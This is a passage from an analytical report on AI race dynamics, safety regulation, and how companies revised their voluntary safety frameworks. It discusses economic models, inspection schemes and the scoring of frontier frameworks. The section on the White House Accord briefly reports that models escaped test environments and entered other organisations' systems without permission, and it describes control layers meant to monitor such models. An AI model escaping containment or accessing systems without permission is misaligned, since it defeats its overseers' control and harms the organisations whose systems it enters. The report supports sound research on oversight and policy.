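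If every developer is required to do more safety work, racing developers respond by doing more capability research. In Gan's model, when every developer's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent, they raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4.1 percent. Developers also speed up when safety research improves. If it were a quarter more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged pace, but it falls to 66 percent at the faster pace, so most of the benefit remains.

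Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Because the Accord lets each company choose its own speed, neither it nor a law with the same terms would slow the race in the model. Its audits could still lower the risk by increasing safety effort, but Gan does not model how well they work, so the conclusion is more about the Accord's effect on speed than its overall value.

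### Which results survive other assumptions

Gan's 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed is at the high end, so Gan also runs the model with 25 percent. The common rule then lowers the probability to 3.8 percent. For a racing developer to accept a month of delay, the delay must still achieve 6.9 times as much as it must under the common rule, down from 33 times. The contest for the prize now explains 44 percent of the gap on average, so it is the main cause of racing only if the danger is high.

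The set-up stops working when the danger is below about 11.8 percent, where ordinary impatience and the shared hazard would push developers past the 50 percent research share even without a prize. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 5 to 10 percent. The surveys did not cover a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future, but anyone who thinks the risk is that low even at full speed can't rely on Gan's figures.

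The length of the takeoff matters less if it is long. If the takeoff would last 36 months at full speed, the common rule still lowers the risk to 4 percent. If it would last less than about 13 months, 50 percent research is not a stable choice at any contest strength. If *κ* keeps its original value, developers facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put all the computing power they can into capability research.

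Slowing down helps only if safety research is productive. If developers learned nothing from it, an extra month would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow them down. Developers therefore need to spend the extra time on safety research, which they could not do in the earlier example of a pause because all computing power went to customers.

Gan also fixes the safety share and leaves customer revenue out of developers' goals. Racing developers with a 25 percent safety share can therefore put the other 75 percent into research and serve no customers, which no real company could do for long. Because the safety share is fixed, the model can't show whether competition makes developers neglect safety work. The evidence for that effect comes from Armstrong and colleagues and from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

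The direction of the main result is the same in every case where Gan reports outcomes for both racing and a common rule. Developers run more risk when they race because each keeps the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger, which is easy to check without the model. The exact numbers, including 69 months and 6 percent, describe one scenario. Gan calculates the effect of one developer's restraint only for the high-danger baseline, so the 27 percent figure is less well tested than the gap between racing and a common rule.

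### When developers can watch each other

In Gan's model, developers choose once and never respond to each other. Real companies constantly change their plans, which might allow them to hold back as long as their rivals do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine this possibility by modeling two companies that can, at any moment, choose a speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed).

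A safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, slower than full speed. Catastrophe is possible only while the more advanced company is above the threshold. The distance between them is close to the safety lag, but measured in capability rather than in months. Each company's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's capability grows. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold:

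- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing sustains itself and the companies can't keep to the safe pace.
- Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing can sustain themselves.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing sustains itself, but racing at full speed regardless of the danger does not.

If *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety progress speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. With a constant hazard of 0.3 above the threshold, companies would race when *g* = 0.5 but could pace themselves when *g* = 0.9. Faster safety research therefore protects people directly and also makes it easier for companies to hold back.

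When the hazard lies between the boundaries, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing immediately. This small difference is enough to keep the race going, although both companies would prefer a joint slowdown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies soon expressed support. Such statements might shift expectations enough to change the outcome if the hazard lies between the boundaries, but below the lower boundary each company would still gain by racing.

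Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain. A company that can hide its internal progress for a time *L* before releasing a model can race unseen and gain a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If its rival works at half speed (*g* = 0.5), six months of secrecy gives a lead worth three months of work at full speed, which the company keeps even if the rival then starts racing too. At intermediate levels of danger, companies keep restraining their pace only if *L* is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator with access to internal work, such as METR, could shorten *L*. Companies could benefit from committing to give an evaluator this access.

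This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge raises the risk. But the teams in their model learn how close the race is without being able to respond to each other's moves. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond when a rival speeds up, but only if they can see it. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic for companies that release several models a year. Still, they study only two companies and treat safety progress as something neither company controls.

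The two recent models also differ on whether restraint needs a limit on speed. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each developer would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that it can hold if the danger is high enough and cheating is detected quickly. On their account, a law that only made internal progress visible might slow a race without setting a speed limit. Such a law would be much easier to write, but it would do nothing if the danger were too low to make companies want restraint.

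### How many developers, and how strong

More developers usually mean a faster race. In Gan's model, two developers put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research and run a 53 percent risk, while four or five put in 95 percent and run an 81 percent risk. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, the share of computing power put into capability research can fall as more developers enter, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, from one developer to five.

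Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they assume that the whole industry shares a fixed pool of resources. When more companies split the pool, less of it goes to safety and more to speed. Above a certain number of companies, they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, even though building it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. This could explain why executives warn about a technology while spending billions to build it. It also gives companies a selfish reason to support rules that bind everyone, since such rules relieve the pressure to keep up.

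Limiting resources is a less reliable remedy. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in this model, but when there are few companies, some of those resources can also go towards safety. Jensen and colleagues find something similar for subsidised computing power. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because that developer can win easily even while being careful. A small subsidy can do harm if it makes the race closer by helping a weaker developer catch up with the leader.

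These results favour a few strong developers over many equal ones, but they leave out most of the usual reasons to worry about monopoly. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention warn it could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. So a merger that reduced racing might still be bad for the public.

### Rivals in other countries

A national rule binds only the developers within that government's reach. Tan's *The Suicide Region* examines why the United States and China have both sped up their spending on AI, even though extreme uncertainty normally gives an investor reason to wait. Tan explains this as a contest to move first, in which a side that waits risks the other getting there sooner.

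In Gan's companion model of two countries, introduced earlier, a domestic common rule still helps, but much less than in an industry with no foreign competitors. The 0.06 percent research share that was best in that case would let a follower six months behind overtake the leader after about 13.6 months. The best constant share that keeps the lead is 2.5 percent, which gives a 57 percent probability of a global catastrophe, compared with 80 percent when both countries race. If the leader also raised its safety share to 25 percent and used 5 percent for capability research, the probability would be 41 percent.

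A leader with a six-month advantage could pause alone for about 12 months before losing it, because most of the follower's early progress comes from copying, which slows as the gap closes. If safety research continues, a pause of that length lowers the global probability to 29 percent. If both countries pause for 12 months, the probability is only slightly lower, at 27 percent. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause, and at 24 months the probability falls to 7 percent.

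A longer pause needs inspections that make cheating unattractive. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race. Let *m* be the rate at which inspectors detect cheating each month, and *w* the number of months the other country has to respond before the cheat becomes decisive. Cheating doesn't pay if

*m* × *w* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383.

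With 12 months to respond, the inspection intensity *m* has to be about 0.032, which gives only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheating country in time. That is enough because a country that is caught ends up in the open race. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. After 24 months of compliance, the time to respond has shrunk to 5.7 months, and inspections would have to be about twice as intensive. In Gan's example, the burden of those inspections would outweigh the agreement's benefit to either country, and voluntary cooperation lasts until about month 19.

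| Change to the agreement | Month until which both countries would keep to it |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never starts |

Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so the months are not forecasts. More generally, an agreement can weaken even while both sides obey it and the visible gap between them stays the same. Countries with similar computing power start with less time to respond, so they need closer inspection.

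The low probabilities also depend on the strong assumption that the first country to finish the takeoff period ends the danger from the other. If the follower's development remains dangerous after the leader finishes, the probability under a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent instead of 7 percent. A pause that ends without a plan for the slower country may therefore postpone much of the risk rather than remove it.

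### The case that competition rewards safety

Competition also gives companies reasons to be careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe these incentives in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, but doubt that they are sufficient for AI. Customers who can tell that a product is unsafe avoid it or pay less for it. A company that harms people may also lose its reputation, face lawsuits and attract stricter regulation. Where these pressures work well, careful companies gain customers from careless ones.

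For some AI products, speed and safety may hardly conflict. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. Being first may also matter less than developers fear, because a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes and may know better what regulators will require. In Gan's terms, this would weaken the contest. Halving *κ* cuts the research share of racing developers from 50 to 8 percent and the risk from 75 to 49 percent, a larger fall than one developer's restraint or a 25 percent safety share achieves.

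This is a serious objection because the race models mostly leave these rewards out. Gan ignores revenue from customers, and profits in Fudenberg and Koh's model depend only on capability until a disaster occurs. If customers strongly preferred the safer AI system, both race models would overstate the incentive to race.

But the rewards for safety depend on who suffers the harm and whether buyers can foresee it. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, whose safety passengers can't judge. They also point out that faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who bought the car. Competition should therefore give developers the most reason to adopt safety measures that customers notice, such as those against false answers or leaked data. It should give them much less reason to stop a customer from using a model to attack someone else.

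Liability could close part of that gap by making developers pay for harm to outsiders. In Gan's model, risk falls from 75 to 33 percent when each developer takes into account all the danger its own research adds, so the effect could be large. But courts award damages after the harm, and a company can lose no more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit may be enough to change a developer's choices when the possible harm is moderate, but it adds almost nothing to the loss a developer already faces from a catastrophe that would destroy it along with its victims.

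## When a safety rule raises safety effort and when it backfires

Most AI laws require safety measures rather than limit how fast companies develop AI, and their effect depends partly on how companies they don't cover respond. One company usually trains a general-purpose model and others adapt it into products, such as a chatbot for hospital patients. All of them can do safety work, but if a law makes one company do more, another may do less, much as drivers may take more risks in safer cars.

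### How a weak minimum can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse this problem as a game between a developer and a specialist that builds on the developer's model. The game runs in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
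3. The developer brings the model to safety level *a*.
4. The specialist brings the finished product to safety level *b*, which can't be lower than *a*.
5. Customers pay in proportion to *b*.

Either company can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing. Each further improvement in safety costs more than the last, so costs rise with the square of the improvement. The profits are

developer: *δrb* − *c*<sub>0</sub>*a*²

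specialist: (1 − *δ*)*rb* − *c*<sub>1</sub>(*b* − *a*)²

where *δ* is the developer's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue per unit of safety, and *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> set the costs.

Suppose *r*, *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> all equal 1, and the companies always split the revenue evenly. Without a rule, the specialist earns half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds. It adds 0.25, however much the developer has added, because any more would cost it more than it would earn. The developer also adds 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

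Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4. The product is already at 0.5, but the rule changes what happens if the developer does no safety work. Before the rule, the specialist would have added only 0.25 in that case, and the developer would have earned 0.125. Under the rule, the specialist has to reach 0.4 alone, so the developer earns 0.2 without spending anything. That is more than the 0.1875 it earns by investing, so it stops investing and safety falls to 0.4. The specialist's profit drops to 0.04, but it stays because quitting would earn it nothing.

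The table applies the same formulas to other rules.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
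| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, the rule backfires if the specialist's minimum lies between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing. Above 0.5, the rule requires more safety than the companies would have provided without it. A high minimum for the specialist alone raises safety, but the developer then does just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit.

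The effect does not depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with squared costs, some minimum placed on the specialist alone backfires for any revenue split that gives both companies a share. This happens because a minimum just below the unregulated level costs the developer almost no revenue but lets it cut its safety spending sharply. The harmful range is narrower when the developer's share is small, running only from 0.45 to 0.5 if the developer gets a fifth of the revenue instead of half. The rule can also backfire if the companies renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the minimum.

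### When both companies gain from a rule

The last row of the table shows the most encouraging result. With a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without a rule.

They could not easily reach this outcome by promising each other to do more. Once the developer has reached 0.5, the specialist earns 0.25 by keeping its promise and going to 1, but 0.31 by stopping at 0.75. The developer can expect this, and it would then earn only 0.13, less than if it had promised nothing. The rule works as a commitment device because it lets each company rely on the other. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason some companies openly ask for regulation.

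In another version of the model, companies invest in performance as well as safety. Across 49,686 simulated cases, rules backfired when they applied mainly to the specialist and required slightly less safety than the companies would have provided anyway. The rules that benefited both companies placed roughly equal requirements on each.

A "weak" rule here is one that requires the specialist to meet a minimum below what the companies already do. California's SB 53 also requires little that leading companies were not already doing, but its main duties fall on developers, so the model is no reason to expect it to backfire in this way.

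The model also assumes that a specialist can replace the developer's safety work with its own. This is plausible for a chatbot that gives poor medical advice, since a hospital supplier can test and correct its answers. It is much less plausible for theft of an AI model's weights, which only the developer can prevent. The risk that a rule backfires is therefore greatest for harms that specialists can address, where regulating specialists also seems most natural.

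### Why another model finds no backfiring

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion about weak rules. In its economic model, one provider supplies a general-purpose AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider first invests in safety, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. The firms add their own safety training before competing for customers.

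Safety work in this model means collecting examples and training on them, which makes accidents rarer. Each firm has a target, *k<sub>m</sub>*, beyond which further training costs more than it saves in accidents. If the provider has trained on *n* examples, the firm adds

*k* = max(0, *k<sub>m</sub>* − *n*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)

examples of its own. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's general examples carry over to the firm's task. With *ρ* = 0.5, for instance, 3,600 of the provider's examples do as much as 60 of the firm's own.

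Suppose the firm's target is 100 and the provider supplies the equivalent of 60. The table shows how different rules would change their work, assuming everyone stays in the market. The numbers are illustrative, but the responses follow from Tsoy's results.

| Rule | Provider supplies | Each firm adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Firms' products must reach 80 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
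| Firms' products must reach 130 | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| Auditors require 80 from the provider | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Auditors require 130 from the provider | 130 | 0 | 130 |

A weak rule for the firms is harmless here, and a strong one raises safety without reducing the provider's effort. A modest audit of the provider only moves work from the firms to the provider, but this can still be worthwhile because the provider does the work once for all the firms. The provider tends to invest too little on its own because it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees.

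The two models reach different results because they make different assumptions about what happens when the developer neglects safety. In Tsoy's model, the firms make up the whole shortfall even without a rule, so a weak minimum gives the developer no new reason to cut back. In Laufer and colleagues' model, without a rule, the specialist adds the same amount of safety however little the developer does, so the developer can rely on the specialist to fill the gap only once a rule requires it. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Regulators could investigate which assumption is more accurate by checking whether companies do more safety work of their own when they switch to a less safe model.

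The two models share several results that matter more for policy. A high enough minimum for the finished product raises safety, and a minimum for the developer does not lower it. Developers may do less safety work than would be best for the industry as a whole. A rule can also be so strict that companies give up on the product, which would leave customers without its benefits.

Tsoy also finds that while firms are still adding safety work of their own, subsidising that work raises the total, whereas subsidising the provider mostly changes who does it. Once the provider does all the safety work, subsidising the provider helps instead. Larger fines for accidents raise investment but reduce profits. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the access fee, because the provider passes on the cost. To improve safety through liability, a government therefore has to increase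 the total that companies owe for accidents. Even this can fail if the accidents are hard to prevent and the extra cost leaves companies with less reason to invest.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, so these results apply best to ordinary failures such as offensive answers or bad advice. Markets reward companies less for protecting outsiders, so when a weak rule leaves a company's own safety target unchanged, that target may be inadequate for harms to outsiders.

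### Paying inspectors and pricing computing power

Enforcement also depends on inspectors' incentives. In a regulatory market, the government sets safety targets and requires AI companies to hire licensed private regulators, who compete to check whether the companies meet those targets. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) simulates two ways of paying these regulators.

Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails to keep them investing in good detection tools. Companies behave safely when they see that a regulator has invested in these tools, so that regulator catches nobody and earns no bounty. It then stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues propose a "vigilant incentive" instead, which pays regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour. In their main example, good tools cost a regulator 1 and catch 60 percent of unsafe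 companies, and the government pays 1.2. If companies behave safely only under regulators with good tools, such a regulator earns −1 under the bounty and 0.2 under the vigilant incentive, while a regulator without good tools earns 0 under either.

The government can withhold payment only after it discovers what a regulator missed, so it still needs its own inspectors. Generous payments can also cause overregulation, where regulators slow companies down even though the risk is low. Bova and colleagues find that regulatory markets balance these dangers better than direct government regulation when the risk is uncertain, but only with the right payments.

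Governments can also influence safety through the price of computing power. Developers can spend that power on either performance or safety, so making it more expensive reduces both. Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price for everyone improves safety if and only if

*θ* > *α*/*β*.

*α* and *β* measure how strongly safety and performance respond to extra computing power, and *θ* measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. If safety and performance respond equally, *α*/*β* is 1, and a higher price helps only if a 1 percent gain in performance reduces safety by more than 1 percent at the same safety spending. Nobody has measured *θ* well enough to say whether this is true of frontier models.

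Another option is to subsidise the more careful developer, but Jensen and colleagues find that this often lowers safety when that developer is only somewhat more careful than its rivals. The rivals may cut corners to keep up. Tsoy's subsidies avoid part of this problem because they pay specifically for safety work, although inspectors would again have to distinguish that work from capability research.

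### Whether rules slow safety work in practice

The models leave out much of the daily work of complying with a law, which critics argue takes time away from safety research. *California SB 53 — Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers*, on the legal website JD Supra, advises companies to form a compliance group that includes AI researchers as well as lawyers and security staff. Compliance may also take more hours than officials forecast. For a separate California rule on risk assessments, the state estimated 120 hours of work in the first year. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* asked chatbots to play compliance officers, and two of them estimated 400 to 580 hours.

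Even 580 hours is less than a third of one employee's year, which is trivial for a frontier developer, although frontier safety rules may require more. The greater burden would be on the time of experienced safety researchers, who are hard to replace. LawAI (2026), a research institute for law and AI, expects AI to make some compliance tasks cheaper. It proposes "automatability triggers", which would delay a regulation until AI tools can automate compliance with it. This would prevent much wasted work, but it could delay protections that people need now. Automated reports are also useful only if someone acts on them.

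Regulation could also slow safety research by making companies less willing to cooperate with government scientists. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes this objection to turning the UK's AISI into a regulator. It suggests keeping AISI as a separate source of expertise that advises an independent regulator. That seems sensible, because a company may be more open about a failed safeguard with a research partner than with an agency that can fine it.

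A stronger objection is that laws can keep companies running outdated tests. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) found that nearly every major regulation in force or in draft assumed that new capabilities came mainly from larger initial training runs, an assumption that has become less reliable. Legislators can reduce the problem by putting the goal in the statute and letting a specialist body update the tests. SB 53 partly does this by requiring a state department to review its definitions every year. But a review helps only if someone acts on its findings, and frequent changes give companies more chances to lobby for easier tests.

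Companies also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's chief executive did in May 2023 when he said the company might pull out of the European Union if it could not comply with the coming AI rules. OpenAI later signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. As METR explains, the EU's safety requirements cover any frontier company that deploys a sufficiently large model there, wherever the company is based. A company that moved its offices out of the EU would still have to comply unless it also gave up its European customers.

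*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that good regulation often helps innovation by reducing uncertainty. It cites a 2017 review which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is useful evidence against the most alarming predictions, though findings about factories may not apply to AI laboratories. Abiri also argues that AI leads are too short-lived to justify sacrificing safety, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. But a small lead can also be a reason not to slow down alone, because the leader would lose it sooner. The threat to relocate is therefore weak against rules tied to a large market, but foreign competition remains a serious concern for rules that slow capability research in one country.

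The last objection is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the technology companies that call for regulation often help write it, and so protect themselves from competition. AI regulation is especially vulnerable to capture because the technology changes quickly and the companies know far more about it than officials do.

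Capture is hard to prove. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a rule can match a company's wishes without the company having caused it, and that large studies of public comments find at best weak links between the requests and the final rules. Companies can also influence rules outside public consultations, where such studies would miss it. A company may want a rule because it makes other companies' safety work more dependable, as the model of Laufer and colleagues suggests.

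Exempting small companies makes it harder for large ones to use a rule against new competitors. According to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*, SB 53's main duties apply to only about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a start-up can compete with them without the same compliance costs. But large companies can also use their influence to keep a law undemanding, and exempting small companies does not prevent that.

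### Whether weak laws lead to stronger ones

People who want strict regulation disagree about whether to support weak laws in the meantime, which supporters see as a first step. A law that requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers may do little to make a model safer directly, but it can reveal problems that persuade legislators to go further. It can also give an agency the staff and knowledge needed to enforce a stricter law.

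Opponents of weak laws worry that they use up political support. Legislators can say they have already dealt with the problem, and campaigners may spend years on a bill that changes little. This harm is smaller when no stronger bill is competing for the same votes.

There is little evidence on whether passing a weak law makes a stronger one more likely. In other fields, strong laws followed some weak ones but not others, and where they did, growing public concern could have produced both. Psychology studies have found mixed results on whether people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one, and a legislature may not behave like an individual. The case is stronger for reporting laws, because they provide information that a stricter law would need. A law that only requires companies to publish general principles provides much less of that information.

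Strictness alone doesn't determine whether a law improves safety, even when everyone agrees that the law is weak. In the illustration based on Laufer and colleagues' model, raising the specialist's minimum from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers safety, while raising it from 0.4 to 1 more than doubles safety. Better enforcement can also lower safety. If nobody enforced the minimum of 0.4, the companies would ignore it and safety would stay at 0.5, but perfect enforcement would reduce safety to 0.4. Adding a minimum of 0.5 for the developer would prevent that fall, even if the specialist's minimum stayed the same.

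## What AI companies did under voluntary commitments

Since 2023, leading AI companies have made safety promises that they face no legal penalty for breaking. Their record is the closest available test of light regulation, although nobody knows what they would have done under stricter rules. If competition works as the race models assume, companies should keep the easy promises and drop those that would slow them down while rivals carry on.

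### The promises

In 2023 companies promised the White House, among other things, to test their models before release and to protect model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company on public evidence of what it had done. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent.

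The scores measure openness as well as safety work, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. A company that did the work without disclosing it would have scored no better than one that did nothing. The commitments were also often too vague to establish what would satisfy them, and the White House set up no way to monitor compliance.

At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve developers have done so. This promise was easier to check than the 2023 promises because outsiders could see whether a framework existed and what it contained.

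The next American agreement was less open. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies and agreed on a new voluntary framework for frontier models, but did not publish it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Outsiders therefore can't check whether a company is following it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. President Donald Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

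- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and make sure it does not break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three and receives their reports

The Accord came after several failures. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed tests in which their models got out of the test environment, and Anthropic had reported four cases of models entering other organisations' systems without permission.

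The Accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions possible later laws but commits nobody to them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic described the Accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

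Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the twelve frameworks that followed the Seoul summit. They scored every company on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could improve a lot by adopting each other's practices.

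| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from combining peers' best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks those decisions. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies can appoint a risk officer or an auditor without any scientific breakthrough, so a law could raise standards quickly here. Three of the Accord's four layers address this weakness.

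In risk analysis, however, even the combined best practices reach only 39 percent, which suggests that part of the obstacle is a lack of scientific knowledge. A law that set a much higher standard might require something nobody yet knows how to do.

Companies also left themselves wide discretion. Many wrote that they "may consider" a step as serious as a pause, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured their models' danger relative to competitors' models, which would allow standards to fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

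These scores are low partly because the standard is strict. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for a young industry. They also scored only whether a commitment appears in the document, not its quality or whether the company honours it, so a score of 18 percent does not mean that a company does 18 percent of the safety work it should.

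### How companies rewrote their frameworks

A company can change a voluntary framework whenever it likes. To see how companies used that freedom, Zhu collected every public version that could be found of the twelve developers' frameworks for *Silent Revision* (2026). Seven developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and coded 710 instances of a commitment.

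Zhu compared each commitment in an older version with the newer version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm it was, what the company would disclose or what followed from a result. Zhu then checked whether readers could learn about each material change from the company's own account of the revision alone, such as a changelog or an announcement.

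Seventy-five percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. When companies published an account of their changes, they did not identify 64 percent of all material changes. In about half of those cases, they mentioned the general type of commitment but not what had happened to it. If these cases count as disclosed, the undisclosed share falls to 30 percent.

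Google DeepMind made its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research less specific. The company had defined it as substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number to check, although the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened".

The table totals Zhu's counts for each company. It leaves out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a copy with every edit marked.

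| Company | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Changes its account did not identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% |
| OpenAI | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind | 23 | 17 | 19 | 63% |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

The 75 percent figure looks worse than the full record because it leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, weakenings make up 48 percent of all material changes. The older versions contained 536 commitments, counting each version separately, and companies left about as many untouched as they weakened, removed or moved. Companies were partly replacing old promises with new ones. Whether that was a good exchange depends on the promises, since a new duty to publish a report may not make up for a lost duty to hold back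 a dangerous model.

Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. In their accounts of the revisions, they failed to identify 70 percent of the weakenings and 52 percent of the strengthenings. The share they missed was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account. This need not be deliberate, since, as Zhu points out, the people who write a changelog may be keen to describe the new measures they worked on.

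The coding has important limits. A Claude model did the first round. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted most of the rest after a spot check. Zhu later re-examined every row where repeat runs by the model disagreed with the existing codes. No other person coded the data independently, and Claude's maker is one of the companies in the study.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows and often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was disclosed or only partly disclosed, so the 64 percent figure is fairly uncertain. It also falls to 49 percent if one counts whole sections instead of single commitments. The finding that most changes were weakenings is more reliable. On the sample, the other models put the share of weakenings at 77 and 78 percent, compared with 85 percent in Zhu's coding. Zhu counted any change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment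 as a weakening, but leaving those out lowers the overall share only from 75 to 70 percent.

### How outside experts graded the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, from current harms to governance, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts used 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public material and a company survey.

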